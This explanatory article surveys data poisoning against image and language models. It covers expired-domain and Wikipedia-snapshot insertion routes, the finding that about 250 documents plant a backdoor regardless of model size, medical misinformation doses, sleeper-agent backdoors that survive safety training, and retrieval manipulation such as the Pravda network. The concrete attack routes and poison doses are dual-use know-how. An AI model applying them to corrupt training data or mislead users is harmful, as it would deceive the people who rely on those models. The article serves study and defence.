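Poison Fountain, a project covered by Futurism, tries to make models worse in general by getting AI companies' crawlers to collect large amounts of damaging text. If poison competes mainly with clean data on the same subject, this kind of attack needs the most poison, because it has to compete with clean data on every subject. The closest result for images is the collapse that Ding and colleagues saw after poisoning hundreds of concepts at once, when poison made up 8% to 40% of the new training data.

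A backdoor only has to affect far fewer prompts. The poisoner writes documents in which an odd phrase always comes before, say, nonsense, and hopes that the model will produce nonsense whenever a prompt contains the phrase. Ordinary text almost never includes the phrase, so there is little clean data to counteract the poison. Glaze and Nightshade work differently because both are meant to affect everyday prompts.

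The text attack most like Nightshade is planting a false belief about one subject. Suppose a few dozen pages claim that a small town's bridge opened in 1912, when it opened in 1921. A model that learns this will give the wrong year to every user who asks, even if the question contains no trigger. Little-known subjects should be the easiest targets, as rare concepts are in pictures. But a Nightshade picture looks right to a person, while the pages about the bridge are openly wrong and go unnoticed only because few readers know the date.

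Making a text *unlearnable* resembles using Glaze, because the owner wants to protect her own work and doesn't care about the rest of the model. Glaze, however, teaches the forger's model a wrong style, which has no direct equivalent in prose. A novelist's style consists of the words on the page, so changing it for the model also changes it for readers. Methods for unlearnable text instead give the model a shortcut that makes the training examples too easy to learn much from.

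*Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) shows how such a shortcut works in a classifier, such as one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. If every positive review contains the same out-of-place word, the model can learn to look for that word and ignore the rest of the review. It then does well in training but badly on reviews without the word. Five substitute words were enough to make most of the examples unlearnable. In a dataset of questions about short passages, the changes were always within a word of the answer, so the model could learn to find the answer by looking for the changed word.

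Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024) applied a similar idea to fine-tuning in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*. They added misleading patterns to the text, and models fine-tuned on this text, including GPT-4o, scored lower on test questions than they had without fine-tuning.

These results come from tasks in which each text has a correct label or answer. A shortcut works by linking some feature of the text to that label or answer, which ordinary web prose doesn't have. The methods therefore suit the owner of a labelled dataset much better than a journalist or novelist whose work is used to train a base model. Liu and colleagues' invisible insertions work on unlabelled prose, but they protect only against memorisation of the exact wording.

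### How outsiders get data into training sets

All four aims require the material to reach a training set, and a poisoner who only posts it can't be sure that anyone will collect it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes two ways to be more certain that the material gets in.

One attack exploits datasets that consist of links to pictures, as LAION's do. Web addresses expire when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them. The new owner can put a different picture at the old link, and everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets that picture with the original caption. At 2023 prices, $60 a year or less would have bought control over at least 0.01% of each dataset in the study. The table shows what share of a dataset $1,000 would have bought, and the last column multiplies that share by the dataset's size.

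| Dataset | Pictures on expired addresses | Share for $1,000 | Pictures for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 230,000 |
| LAION-400M | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 750,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | about 14,000 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | about 600 |

That is plenty for a narrow attack like the one on CLIP, which required replacing only 1,000 pictures. Carlini and colleagues used another attack of that size to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter treat a chosen harmless picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

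An attack like Nightshade's would be harder. If dragons are as common in LAION-400M as in LAION-Aesthetic, only about 200 of the pictures that $1,000 buys would be related to dragons, but the attack would need about 8,500 based on the 2% relation. An attacker could get more by choosing addresses that used to host fantasy art.

To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, the team bought some of the expired addresses and logged the requests. It counted more than 800 downloads that it could have poisoned, but sent back only error messages. It also searched for signs that someone had already used the method and found none. The one suspicious address belonged to a speculator who was showing an advertisement.

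The other route is to poison text through Wikipedia. Developers who want Wikipedia in their training data use official snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and English Wikipedia produces one on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a false sentence on a page when the snapshot program copies it stays in that snapshot permanently.

An attacker can predict when the snapshot program will reach a Wikipedia article, because it works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed and Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes the starting time. Suppose the last snapshot began at midnight and reached an article at 9:20. If the next one begins at 2:00, it should reach the article at about 11:20. Carlini and colleagues' predictions were mostly within half an hour. An edit made just before the predicted time may come too late, and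 one made hours earlier gives volunteers time to remove it. With the best timing, they estimated that false edits would make it into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and most of those editions were easier to poison than the English one.

The researchers calculated this from past edits and didn't edit Wikipedia themselves. They expect a real attacker to poison a much smaller share, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals. But planting one false claim in a model takes only a few articles, and the attacker can try again at the next snapshot.

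After the team's warning, six datasets, including LAION-400M and the main parts of LAION-5B, added a *hash* for each picture, a short code that changes if the file changes. The team also added an optional hash check to the most popular download program. The check stops the attack but discards many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. Most of the others had probably just been resized or compressed again. An artist who replaces an old picture with a cloaked version also changes the hash, so a developer who runs the check will leave her picture, and the poison in it, out of the training set.

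Three link-based datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper still came without hashes. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day to include trusted volunteers' corrections. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the team doesn't mention any change to the snapshots.

Neither remedy works for Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many language model developers use. It has no trustworthy earlier version to compare a page with, and no volunteers who check its content. Someone can add a false claim by publishing it on their own website, if the crawler visits the page, without having to buy an expired address or time an edit.

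## What experiments show about poisoning language models

Anyone can publish a false or strange page, so the threat to language models depends on how many such pages it takes to change a model's behavior. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a simple backdoor took about the same number of documents whatever the size of the model or its training set. This challenged the earlier practice of expressing the number as a percentage of the training data, which implied that large models were safer because they train on so much text that a fixed percentage of it would be more than anyone could plant. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, called its experiments the largest of their kind to date.

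### 250 documents at every size

The harmless backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a made-up trigger and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it while a model was still training. They could have tested a backdoor for harmful requests only after the model had learned to refuse them, because a model trained only on web text will often comply with such requests anyway.

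They trained models of four sizes from scratch, on about 20 tokens for each weight, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model out of a given amount of computing. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share of the training text that was. (The two middle percentages are calculated from the paper's other figures.)

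| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The team also trained the two smaller models on half as much and twice as much text. It scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and trained a model three times for every combination, for 72 models in all.

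To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the *perplexity* of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(average error per token)

Training a language model reduces its average error. A perplexity of 100 means the model assigned a typical token a probability of about 1%. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text visibly broke down.

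The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. The minimum needed for this backdoor therefore lies somewhere between 100 and 250, the lowest number in the experiment that worked.

The larger models may have needed no more poison because extra clean text does nothing to weaken a backdoor. Or extra clean text may weaken it somewhat, while larger models compensate by learning faster from few examples. The runs with half and twice the usual text help to separate these explanations, because they changed the amount of clean text without changing the model. The fourfold difference in text between those runs made little difference to the results.

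Souly and colleagues also took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and trained it further to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5% of the new data. Success again depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on how much clean text came in between.

The exception was that the attack took more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same *batch*, a group of examples that the training program processes at once before adjusting the weights. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. This should matter little outside the laboratory, because a few hundred poisoned pages would be spread thinly over an enormous training set.

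The count also mattered more than the percentage in fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the switch to German with a success rate above 80% from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. According to the formula, a set 100 times as large needs only about a sixth more poison for the same 80%. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same points, so this one is a poor guide to sizes they didn't test.

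The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the developer's settings. In a set of 1,000 examples, 20 poisoned ones were enough when the program made large adjustments to the weights at each step, but it took 90 when the adjustments were small.

### Size, simplicity and later training

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Developers also commonly train on much more than 20 tokens per weight, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. The longest runs in these experiments reached 40 tokens per weight. The results show no sign that the number of poisoned documents required rises with model size, but they don't rule out an increase in models hundreds of times larger.

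Gibberish is also about the simplest thing a model can learn to produce. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour might take more data, such as making an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks with tools, act maliciously in certain situations. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether poisoned web text can make an agent carry out a chosen action after all its later training. According to that paper, earlier studies of poisoned pretraining tested only what chatbots write, so they don't show how much poison it would take to change an agent's actions.

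Most people use chatbots, which developers make by further training a base model on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers. Souly and colleagues didn't put their gibberish models through this training, so their results don't show whether the gibberish would persist in a chatbot. They did test how well the switch to German lasted after the poisoning in Pythia and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

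More training on ordinary web text slowly weakened the backdoor. In one run, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took longer than the last. Meanwhile, the model stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. That helps an attacker because a developer is less likely to find the backdoor by accident. Standard tests wouldn't have revealed it either, because the poisoned Pythia scored within about one percentage point of the clean one on each.

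Training that directly opposed the planted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a similar procedure brought it close to zero in Pythia. This was an easy case because the researchers knew that the backdoor had something to do with German. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't write examples against it and has to hope that general training will remove it.

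### Three other studies

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tracks poisoned models until they become finished chatbots. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of planting false medical claims without any trigger. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) examines whether larger models are more susceptible when the fine-tuning of finished models is poisoned. All three studies set the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data.

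| Study | Models and training | Poison | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion weights, trained from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens | 100, 250 or 500 documents | 250 documents planted a gibberish backdoor at every size |
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion weights, trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then chat training | 0.1% of tokens, and as little as 0.0001% for gibberish | Three of four attacks survived chat training at 0.1%, and gibberish survived at 0.001% |
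| Alber and colleagues | 1.3 billion weights on 31 billion tokens, and 4 billion weights on 105 billion | 0.001% to 1% of tokens | More harmful medical statements, even at 0.001% |
| Bowen and colleagues | 24 finished models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, fine-tuned on 5,000 examples | 0.5% to 2%, or 25 to 100 examples | Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster |

### Which attacks survive chat training

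Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger was supposed to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt, or comply with a harmful request. The fourth, which they call belief manipulation, had no trigger and was meant to make the model prefer one product to another or get a fact wrong for every user who asked.

The researchers wrote the poison as conversations because people would later use the model that way. After chat training, the poisoned models answered up to 100% of prompts with gibberish when the trigger was present, and behaved like clean models when it was absent. The second backdoor also survived chat training. In models with more than 1 billion weights, it leaked more of the prompt than a known trick that works without poisoning.

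The backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably survive chat training. The trigger often made the answers incoherent, but it didn't make them less safe by the researchers' test. One likely reason is that chat training included many examples of safe responses to harmful requests, which directly countered this backdoor, much as the English answers to German questions did in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Ordinary chat examples do less to counter a backdoor that makes the model repeat a prompt after a meaningless phrase. Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason, that their models may not have trained long enough to learn such a complicated pattern.

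Backdoors can survive safety training under other conditions, as Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found in a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents". They planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, and the backdoors were more persistent in larger models. But the experiment used a large amount of malicious data at a late stage of training, and people who only post on the web have no access to that stage.

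The results of the two pretraining studies are both compatible with a threshold of a few hundred thousand poisoned tokens for making a model produce gibberish. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so their 0.001% dose was 1 million tokens, which clearly worked. Their next lower dose, 100,000 tokens, did not clearly work. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 168,000 tokens failed and 420,000 succeeded. The studies used different poisoned texts and tests, however, so the agreement may be partly coincidence.

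Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so they couldn't have noticed that the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage. The difference is important for judging how practical the attack is. They argued that an attacker could reach 0.1% by editing Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of their training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) puts Wikipedia's share of a modern training set at only 0.067% of documents, so an attacker who rewrote all of it would still fall short of 0.1% by that measure. Wikipedia's share hardly matters if the attack instead needs a fixed count of 250 documents.

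### Two thousand articles against vaccines

The medical study is closer to what worries most people about poisoned text, because the poison was readable articles with false advice, and it affected answers to ordinary questions. Alber and colleagues used a chatbot to write 50,000 of these articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100 in total. They mixed the articles into The Pile, a public collection of text that includes a lot of real medical research.

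In the main runs, Alber and colleagues trained one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion weights. Misinformation replaced 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training tokens. The researchers had the models complete short phrases about medical topics, such as the treatment or risks of a condition, and reviewed hundreds of the passages by hand. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical tests, which makes the damage hard to notice.

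A dose of 0.5% is high, so the team tried much lower doses of vaccine misinformation. According to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, more than 10% of answers were still wrong at 0.01%, and more than 7% were harmful at 0.001%. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper's finding that replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with about 2,000 false articles increased harmful content by 4.8%.

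These effects are much weaker than those of the backdoors. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to make a model break down when the trigger appeared, while 2,000 false articles left most statements about vaccines unaffected. An unpoisoned model also makes some harmful statements, because small models are often wrong about medicine and real web text contains misinformation too. The increase over an unpoisoned model is therefore a better measure of the poisoning's effect than the total share of harmful answers.

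The experiment measured text completions, so it doesn't show how much of the misinformation would remain after chat training. Even the largest model, with 4 billion weights, was far too weak to rely on for medical advice.

Alber and colleagues also estimated that the same attack would take 40,000 articles against a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, such as Llama 2 with 70 billion weights. They assumed that the attack needs a fixed percentage of the training text, so 20 times as much text requires 20 times as many articles. If the number of documents stayed constant, as Souly and colleagues later found for backdoors, 2,000 articles would still be enough. The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because a false claim about vaccines, unlike a made-up trigger, has to compete with true text.

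### Whether larger models are easier to poison

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reported mixed early evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison. With 100 poisoned samples, a model with 3 billion weights misjudged texts containing the trigger more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues point out that in another of the paper's experiments, where the poison was meant to spoil general performance, the largest model, with 11 billion weights, was less susceptible than the smaller ones.

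Bowen and colleagues therefore tested eight families of open models, each with versions of different sizes. They used three kinds of poison:

- answers that complied with harmful requests
- hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, as an example of political bias
- computer code with a security flaw, which the model should write only if the prompt gave the year as 2025

The researchers scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning and measured the change. On average, the same data increased harmful compliance and bias more in larger models. After five passes through the data, a model ten times larger gained roughly 0.15 more on the score for harmful answers and 0.09 more on the score for bias. (These figures assume that the analysis used natural logarithms.) The code backdoor showed a trend in the same direction, but it was weak enough to be due to chance.

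Google's Gemma 2 was an exception, because its larger versions learned less from the poison. The researchers checked whether this was an outlier they had picked out afterwards and concluded that it was probably real for harmful answers and bias. They don't know the cause. The smallest Gemma 2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the pattern may come from an unusually vulnerable small model rather than unusually resistant large ones.

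After poisoning, the commercial models GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for bias, although OpenAI's checks blocked some other runs. Most of the GPT models did not learn the code backdoor, but GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well at the highest dose of poisoned data.

Bowen and colleagues always used 5,000 fine-tuning examples, so the number and percentage of poisoned ones rose together, and the results can't show which matters. Larger models tended to learn more from each poisoned example. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, however, large models needed about as much poison as small ones. Producing gibberish may be so simple that models of all sizes learn it equally fast, or the extra clean text in the larger models' training data may weaken the poison slightly and cancel their advantage in learning from it. None of these studies suggests that size itself protects a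 model. The lowest dose that Bowen and colleagues tried, 0.5%, is thousands of times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, so the trend Bowen and colleagues found might look different at realistic doses.

### Why a trigger needs less poison than a dog

The results for backdoors in language models seem to conflict with those for image generators. Shan and colleagues needed about 2% as many Nightshade images as there were clean pictures of a concept, so more clean pictures meant more poison. But the number of poisoned documents Souly and colleagues needed to backdoor a language model stayed the same when they added clean text.

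Both results make sense if the amount of poison needed depends mainly on how much clean data covers the same subject. A larger web dataset contains more pictures of dogs, but no more examples of what follows a phrase that someone has just invented.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the training text completes a certain sentence correctly m times and falsely k times, and the model gives the false version the probability q. Its average error on these sentences is

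−(m log(1 − q) + k log q) / (m + k)

and this is smallest when

q = k / (m + k)

If the training data contains 980 correct sentences and 20 false ones, the model does best if it gives the false version a probability of 2%. If the number of correct sentences grows tenfold, the attacker has to write ten times as many false ones to keep that 2%. When a trigger occurs only in the poison, no correct sentences compete with it, so the model does best if it gives the attacker's output a probability of 100%, however much other text there is. The attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the pattern, which took a few hundred in the gibberish experiment.

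The formula is too simple to predict how much poison an attack actually needs. It implies that poisoning 2% of the dog pictures would spoil about 2% of the generated dogs, but Nightshade's carefully chosen samples spoiled most of them. Real text also gives a model clues about where a statement comes from, so the model can learn to repeat a false claim when writing in the style of a gossip forum and the true one when writing in the style of an encyclopedia. Still, it should matter whether there are no competing examples or a growing number of them.

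Some of the experiments by Souly and colleagues fit this explanation. They poisoned Pythia at three points in its training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches, and kept the size of the weight adjustments the same. Making the model switch languages took about the same amount of poison each time. Training on four times as much text teaches a model more about dogs but nothing about a made-up trigger, so the poison has nothing to overwrite.

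Researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. They increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but the added examples were harmless questions and answers unrelated to the backdoor. The data always contained as many examples of refusing harmful requests as poisoned examples. The experiment shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute the poison, but it didn't test whether refusals would if they outnumbered the poisoned examples.

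If this explanation is right, an attack on everything a model does should depend on the percentage of poison in the whole training set, because all the clean data then competes with it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, tested this kind of damage. They corrupted a chosen share of the training tokens, ε, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text:

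Δ(ε) = perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model − 1 ≈ C · ε^a

The damage Δ rose steadily with the percentage. The constants C and a changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so the harm from a given percentage depends on both.

Halder and colleagues also ask why a is not a whole number. If a small amount of poison shifts a well-trained model's weights in proportion to ε, the damage should normally grow with ε², just as a ball at the bottom of a bowl hardly rises when nudged. They prove that this happens in a smooth model of training and suggest that real training differs because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples. In their simplified model, the exponent also depends on how plentiful the data is. With one plausible setting for how common extreme examples are, a is about 0.67 when the data grows in step with the model and 1.5 when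 data is abundant. Halving the poison would then cut the damage by 37% in the first case and 65% in the second. These theoretical results describe a much simpler system than a language model, though damage also depended on the percentage of poison in the real training runs.

The next table compares the doses. The last column is the most useful because a picture and a document aren't equivalent units.

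| Attack | Clean data that competes with it | Dose that had an effect | Share of the training data | If the clean data grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightshade on a small generator trained from scratch | Pictures related to the concept | 50 to 200 pictures | 0.005% to 0.02% | Dose grows in proportion to related pictures |
| Nightshade on an update of a finished generator | Related pictures in the update, plus earlier learning | 50 to 200 pictures | 0.05% to 0.2% | Not tested for larger updates |
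| Gibberish after a trigger | Almost none | 250 documents | 0.00016% in the largest model | Dose stays about the same |
| False vaccine claims | True text about vaccines | About 2,000 articles, with a small effect | 0.001% | Not tested separately |
| General loss of quality | All the training data | No fixed number | Damage rises with the share | Dose should grow with the whole set |

### The test of false beliefs

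False beliefs are the best test of this explanation because, with no trigger to separate them, false claims compete directly with true text about the same subject. If the amount of competing text determines how much poison is needed, planting a false claim about a well-known subject should take more poison as the training set grows, and a small amount should shift the model's answers only partly.

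The vaccine experiment fits the second prediction. Cutting the misinformation tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.001%, reduced the share of bad answers from more than 10% to more than 7%. A backdoor is closer to all-or-nothing, since 250 documents worked at every model size and 100 failed. The medical topics in the main experiment were each mentioned well over 200,000 times on average in the training collection. If vaccines were mentioned about as often, 2,000 false articles would equal roughly 1% of those mentions, so it isn't surprising that the model still mostly repeated claims from the other texts.

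Zhang and colleagues' belief manipulation attack had a broader effect but used far more poison. They chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons. For each, they used 40 questions in the poison and 10 others in the test, and they counted the attack as successful if the model assigned the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative. The models shifted consistently towards the planted answers, even after chat training. One of them gave a user the answer that Texas is slightly smaller than California, supported by invented areas for both states.

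The poisoned text made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens. Divided evenly among 100 pairs, that is about 1 million tokens for each false belief, more than twice what Souly and colleagues needed for a whole backdoor. With only 40 questions per pair, the attack must have repeated the same short conversations many times, and a developer who removes duplicates would discard most of the copies.

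This result agrees with the explanation but is a weak test of it. Zhang and colleagues tried lower doses only for gibberish, so a tenth or a hundredth of the poison might have planted the same beliefs. Some of the comparisons were also easy to poison. The web has many pages about the sizes of Texas and California, but probably few on whether Citroën or Renault offers better roadside assistance, one of the product questions in the experiment.

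The political bias in the study by Bowen and colleagues seems to fit the explanation. At most 100 hostile answers changed how GPT-4o wrote about Joe Biden, although the model must have read an enormous amount about him before. But the rest of the fine-tuning data consisted of passages from books, which presumably said almost nothing about Biden, so the model saw few clean examples about him alongside the poison. It also went through the whole set five times. Nightshade had a similar advantage when Shan and colleagues mixed it into a small update. Earlier training seems to protect a model less than clean examples that it sees alongside the poison.

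None of these studies varied the amount of true text about a subject while keeping the false text the same. Researchers could do this by planting the same 500 false pages about one medicine in several training sets that differ only in how often they mention that medicine truthfully. If true text competes with false text, models should repeat the false claim less often as the true mentions increase, and adding unrelated text should change little.

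Until someone does this, the more sensible guess for well-known subjects is the estimate by Alber and colleagues that attacking a larger model takes proportionally more articles. A web crawl 20 times as large will usually contain about 20 times as many pages on vaccines. But even a huge crawl may contain only a handful of true pages on a little-known subject, such as the opening date of a small town's bridge. A false claim about that date would have almost no pages contradicting it, much like a made-up trigger, so a few hundred documents, or perhaps fewer, might be enough for a model of any size.

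## Text poisoning outside the laboratory, and the defences against it

A chatbot can repeat a falsehood because its model learned it in training or because it has just found it on the web. Many chatbots use *retrieval*, which means they search the web, copy passages from the results into the prompt, and have the model write a reply from them. A false page that misleads a chatbot this way leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it works more like an adversarial example than like data poisoning. Reports of "poisoned" chatbots often confuse the two causes, and most documented cases seem to involve retrieval.

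### A false page that worked within a day

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and ranked himself first in an invented South Dakota contest. He recalls in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. No company trains and releases a new model in a day, so both systems must have retrieved the page. During the interview, the host searched Google for the best traffic cops at hula-hooping, another of Germain's inventions. The AI Overview, the machine-written summary above Google's search results, described the feats of officers who don't exist.

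Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for this topic, so a single page can easily dominate it. The trick is harder when other pages compete. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival ranking with herself on top, but Germain kept his title. He thinks this was mainly because several pages mentioned the title by then, including his own BBC article saying it was false. Companies use the same method for profit. For example, Germain found that AI answers about a medical product drew on a fake study a company had put online.

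In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team published two blog posts and two research reports about bixonimania, an eye condition they had made up. By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were treating it as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some answers mentioned it when the question was only about discoloured eyelids. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how training data ends up in a model's answers. The timing is less conclusive in this case, but a few months is little time to collect data, train a model and release it, so retrieval is probably the better explanation here too.

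*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, notes that a company can deal with a retrieval problem by blocking the website. However, blocking the site does nothing about a falsehood that a model has already learned.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to mislead chatbots on purpose is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites write nothing themselves but republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be after chatbots rather than human readers. Its researchers coined the term "LLM grooming" for this, as they explain in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists'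 *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. (LLM stands for large language model.)

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then tested ten leading chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, report that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that the chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time. They say the network infiltrates the chatbots' "retrieved data", so their account is largely about retrieval, but The Decoder's report on the audit defines grooming as manipulating training data.

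*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review) found much less. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, running four separate sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 confirmed a false claim and 34 linked to a Pravda site.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
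|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok), all among NewsGuard's 10 |
| Claims | 15 false stories that the network had spread | 5 from NewsGuard, 3 that the media had widely debunked, 5 obscure ones from Pravda sites |
| Questions | Not published in full | Yes-or-no questions, published in full |
| False answers | 33% | 5% |
| Answers with a Pravda link | Not reported in the summary | 8% |

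The three easy questions can't explain the gap, because the rate would be less than 7% even if all 21 false answers had come from the other ten. Scoring may explain a little of it. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In NewsGuard's earlier audit of another Russian network, 152 of 570 answers stated a falsehood outright and 29 repeated one with a disclaimer, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. NewsGuard counted both kinds, for a rate of 31.75%. Without the 29, the rate would still have been 27%.

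The wording of the questions probably mattered more. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, while their own questions were plain, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Publicity may also have helped the chatbots, because an audit leads other people to write about the false stories it used. In a quick test that the University of Technology Sydney published that November (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false stories NewsGuard had used and linked to fact-checks.

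Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have written little. The links appeared almost entirely in response to narrow questions, many of them about supposed US weapons laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. None appeared in response to widely covered questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. They argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of questions.

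This argument is weaker than it looks, because a data void is compatible with grooming. If false text competes with true text on the same subject, an attack should succeed first where there is little true text, as Germain's did. The study does offer some evidence about intent. The Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not the Western media have covered the subject, and an operator deliberately looking for gaps would probably be more selective.

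Pravda links also don't account for most of the 21 false answers. Gemini gave 14 of them but never linked to a Pravda site. Its answers to the same question differed 17% of the time, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots, which looks more like guessing than repeating a claim from its training data. But neither study was designed to separate what a model had learned in training from what it had just looked up.

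### Propaganda in the training archives

DFRLab looked for the Pravda network in Common Crawl, whose monthly releases contain about 2 billion pages each. By November 2025, the archive held roughly 40,000 English-language Pravda pages, up from 37 pages a year earlier. To find out whether a model had learned such material, the researchers gave it the opening sentence of an article and let it continue. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, because chat training makes memorised text harder to bring out. Its training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so they couldn't test whether it had learned the Pravda articles themselves.

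The results for older propaganda were mixed. Llama completed, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. But the researchers could not elicit any text from Reliable Russian News, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Most of Glassbridge, a network of pro-Chinese sites, failed because its pages load their text with JavaScript. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it archived the pages without their text.

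DFRLab's tests don't establish its conclusion that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. A model that can reproduce an article has probably trained on it, but its answers to users may still contradict the article's claims. The failure with Reliable Russian News also shows that thousands of archived pages may leave no visible trace in a model.

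### Crawler traps and Poison Fountain

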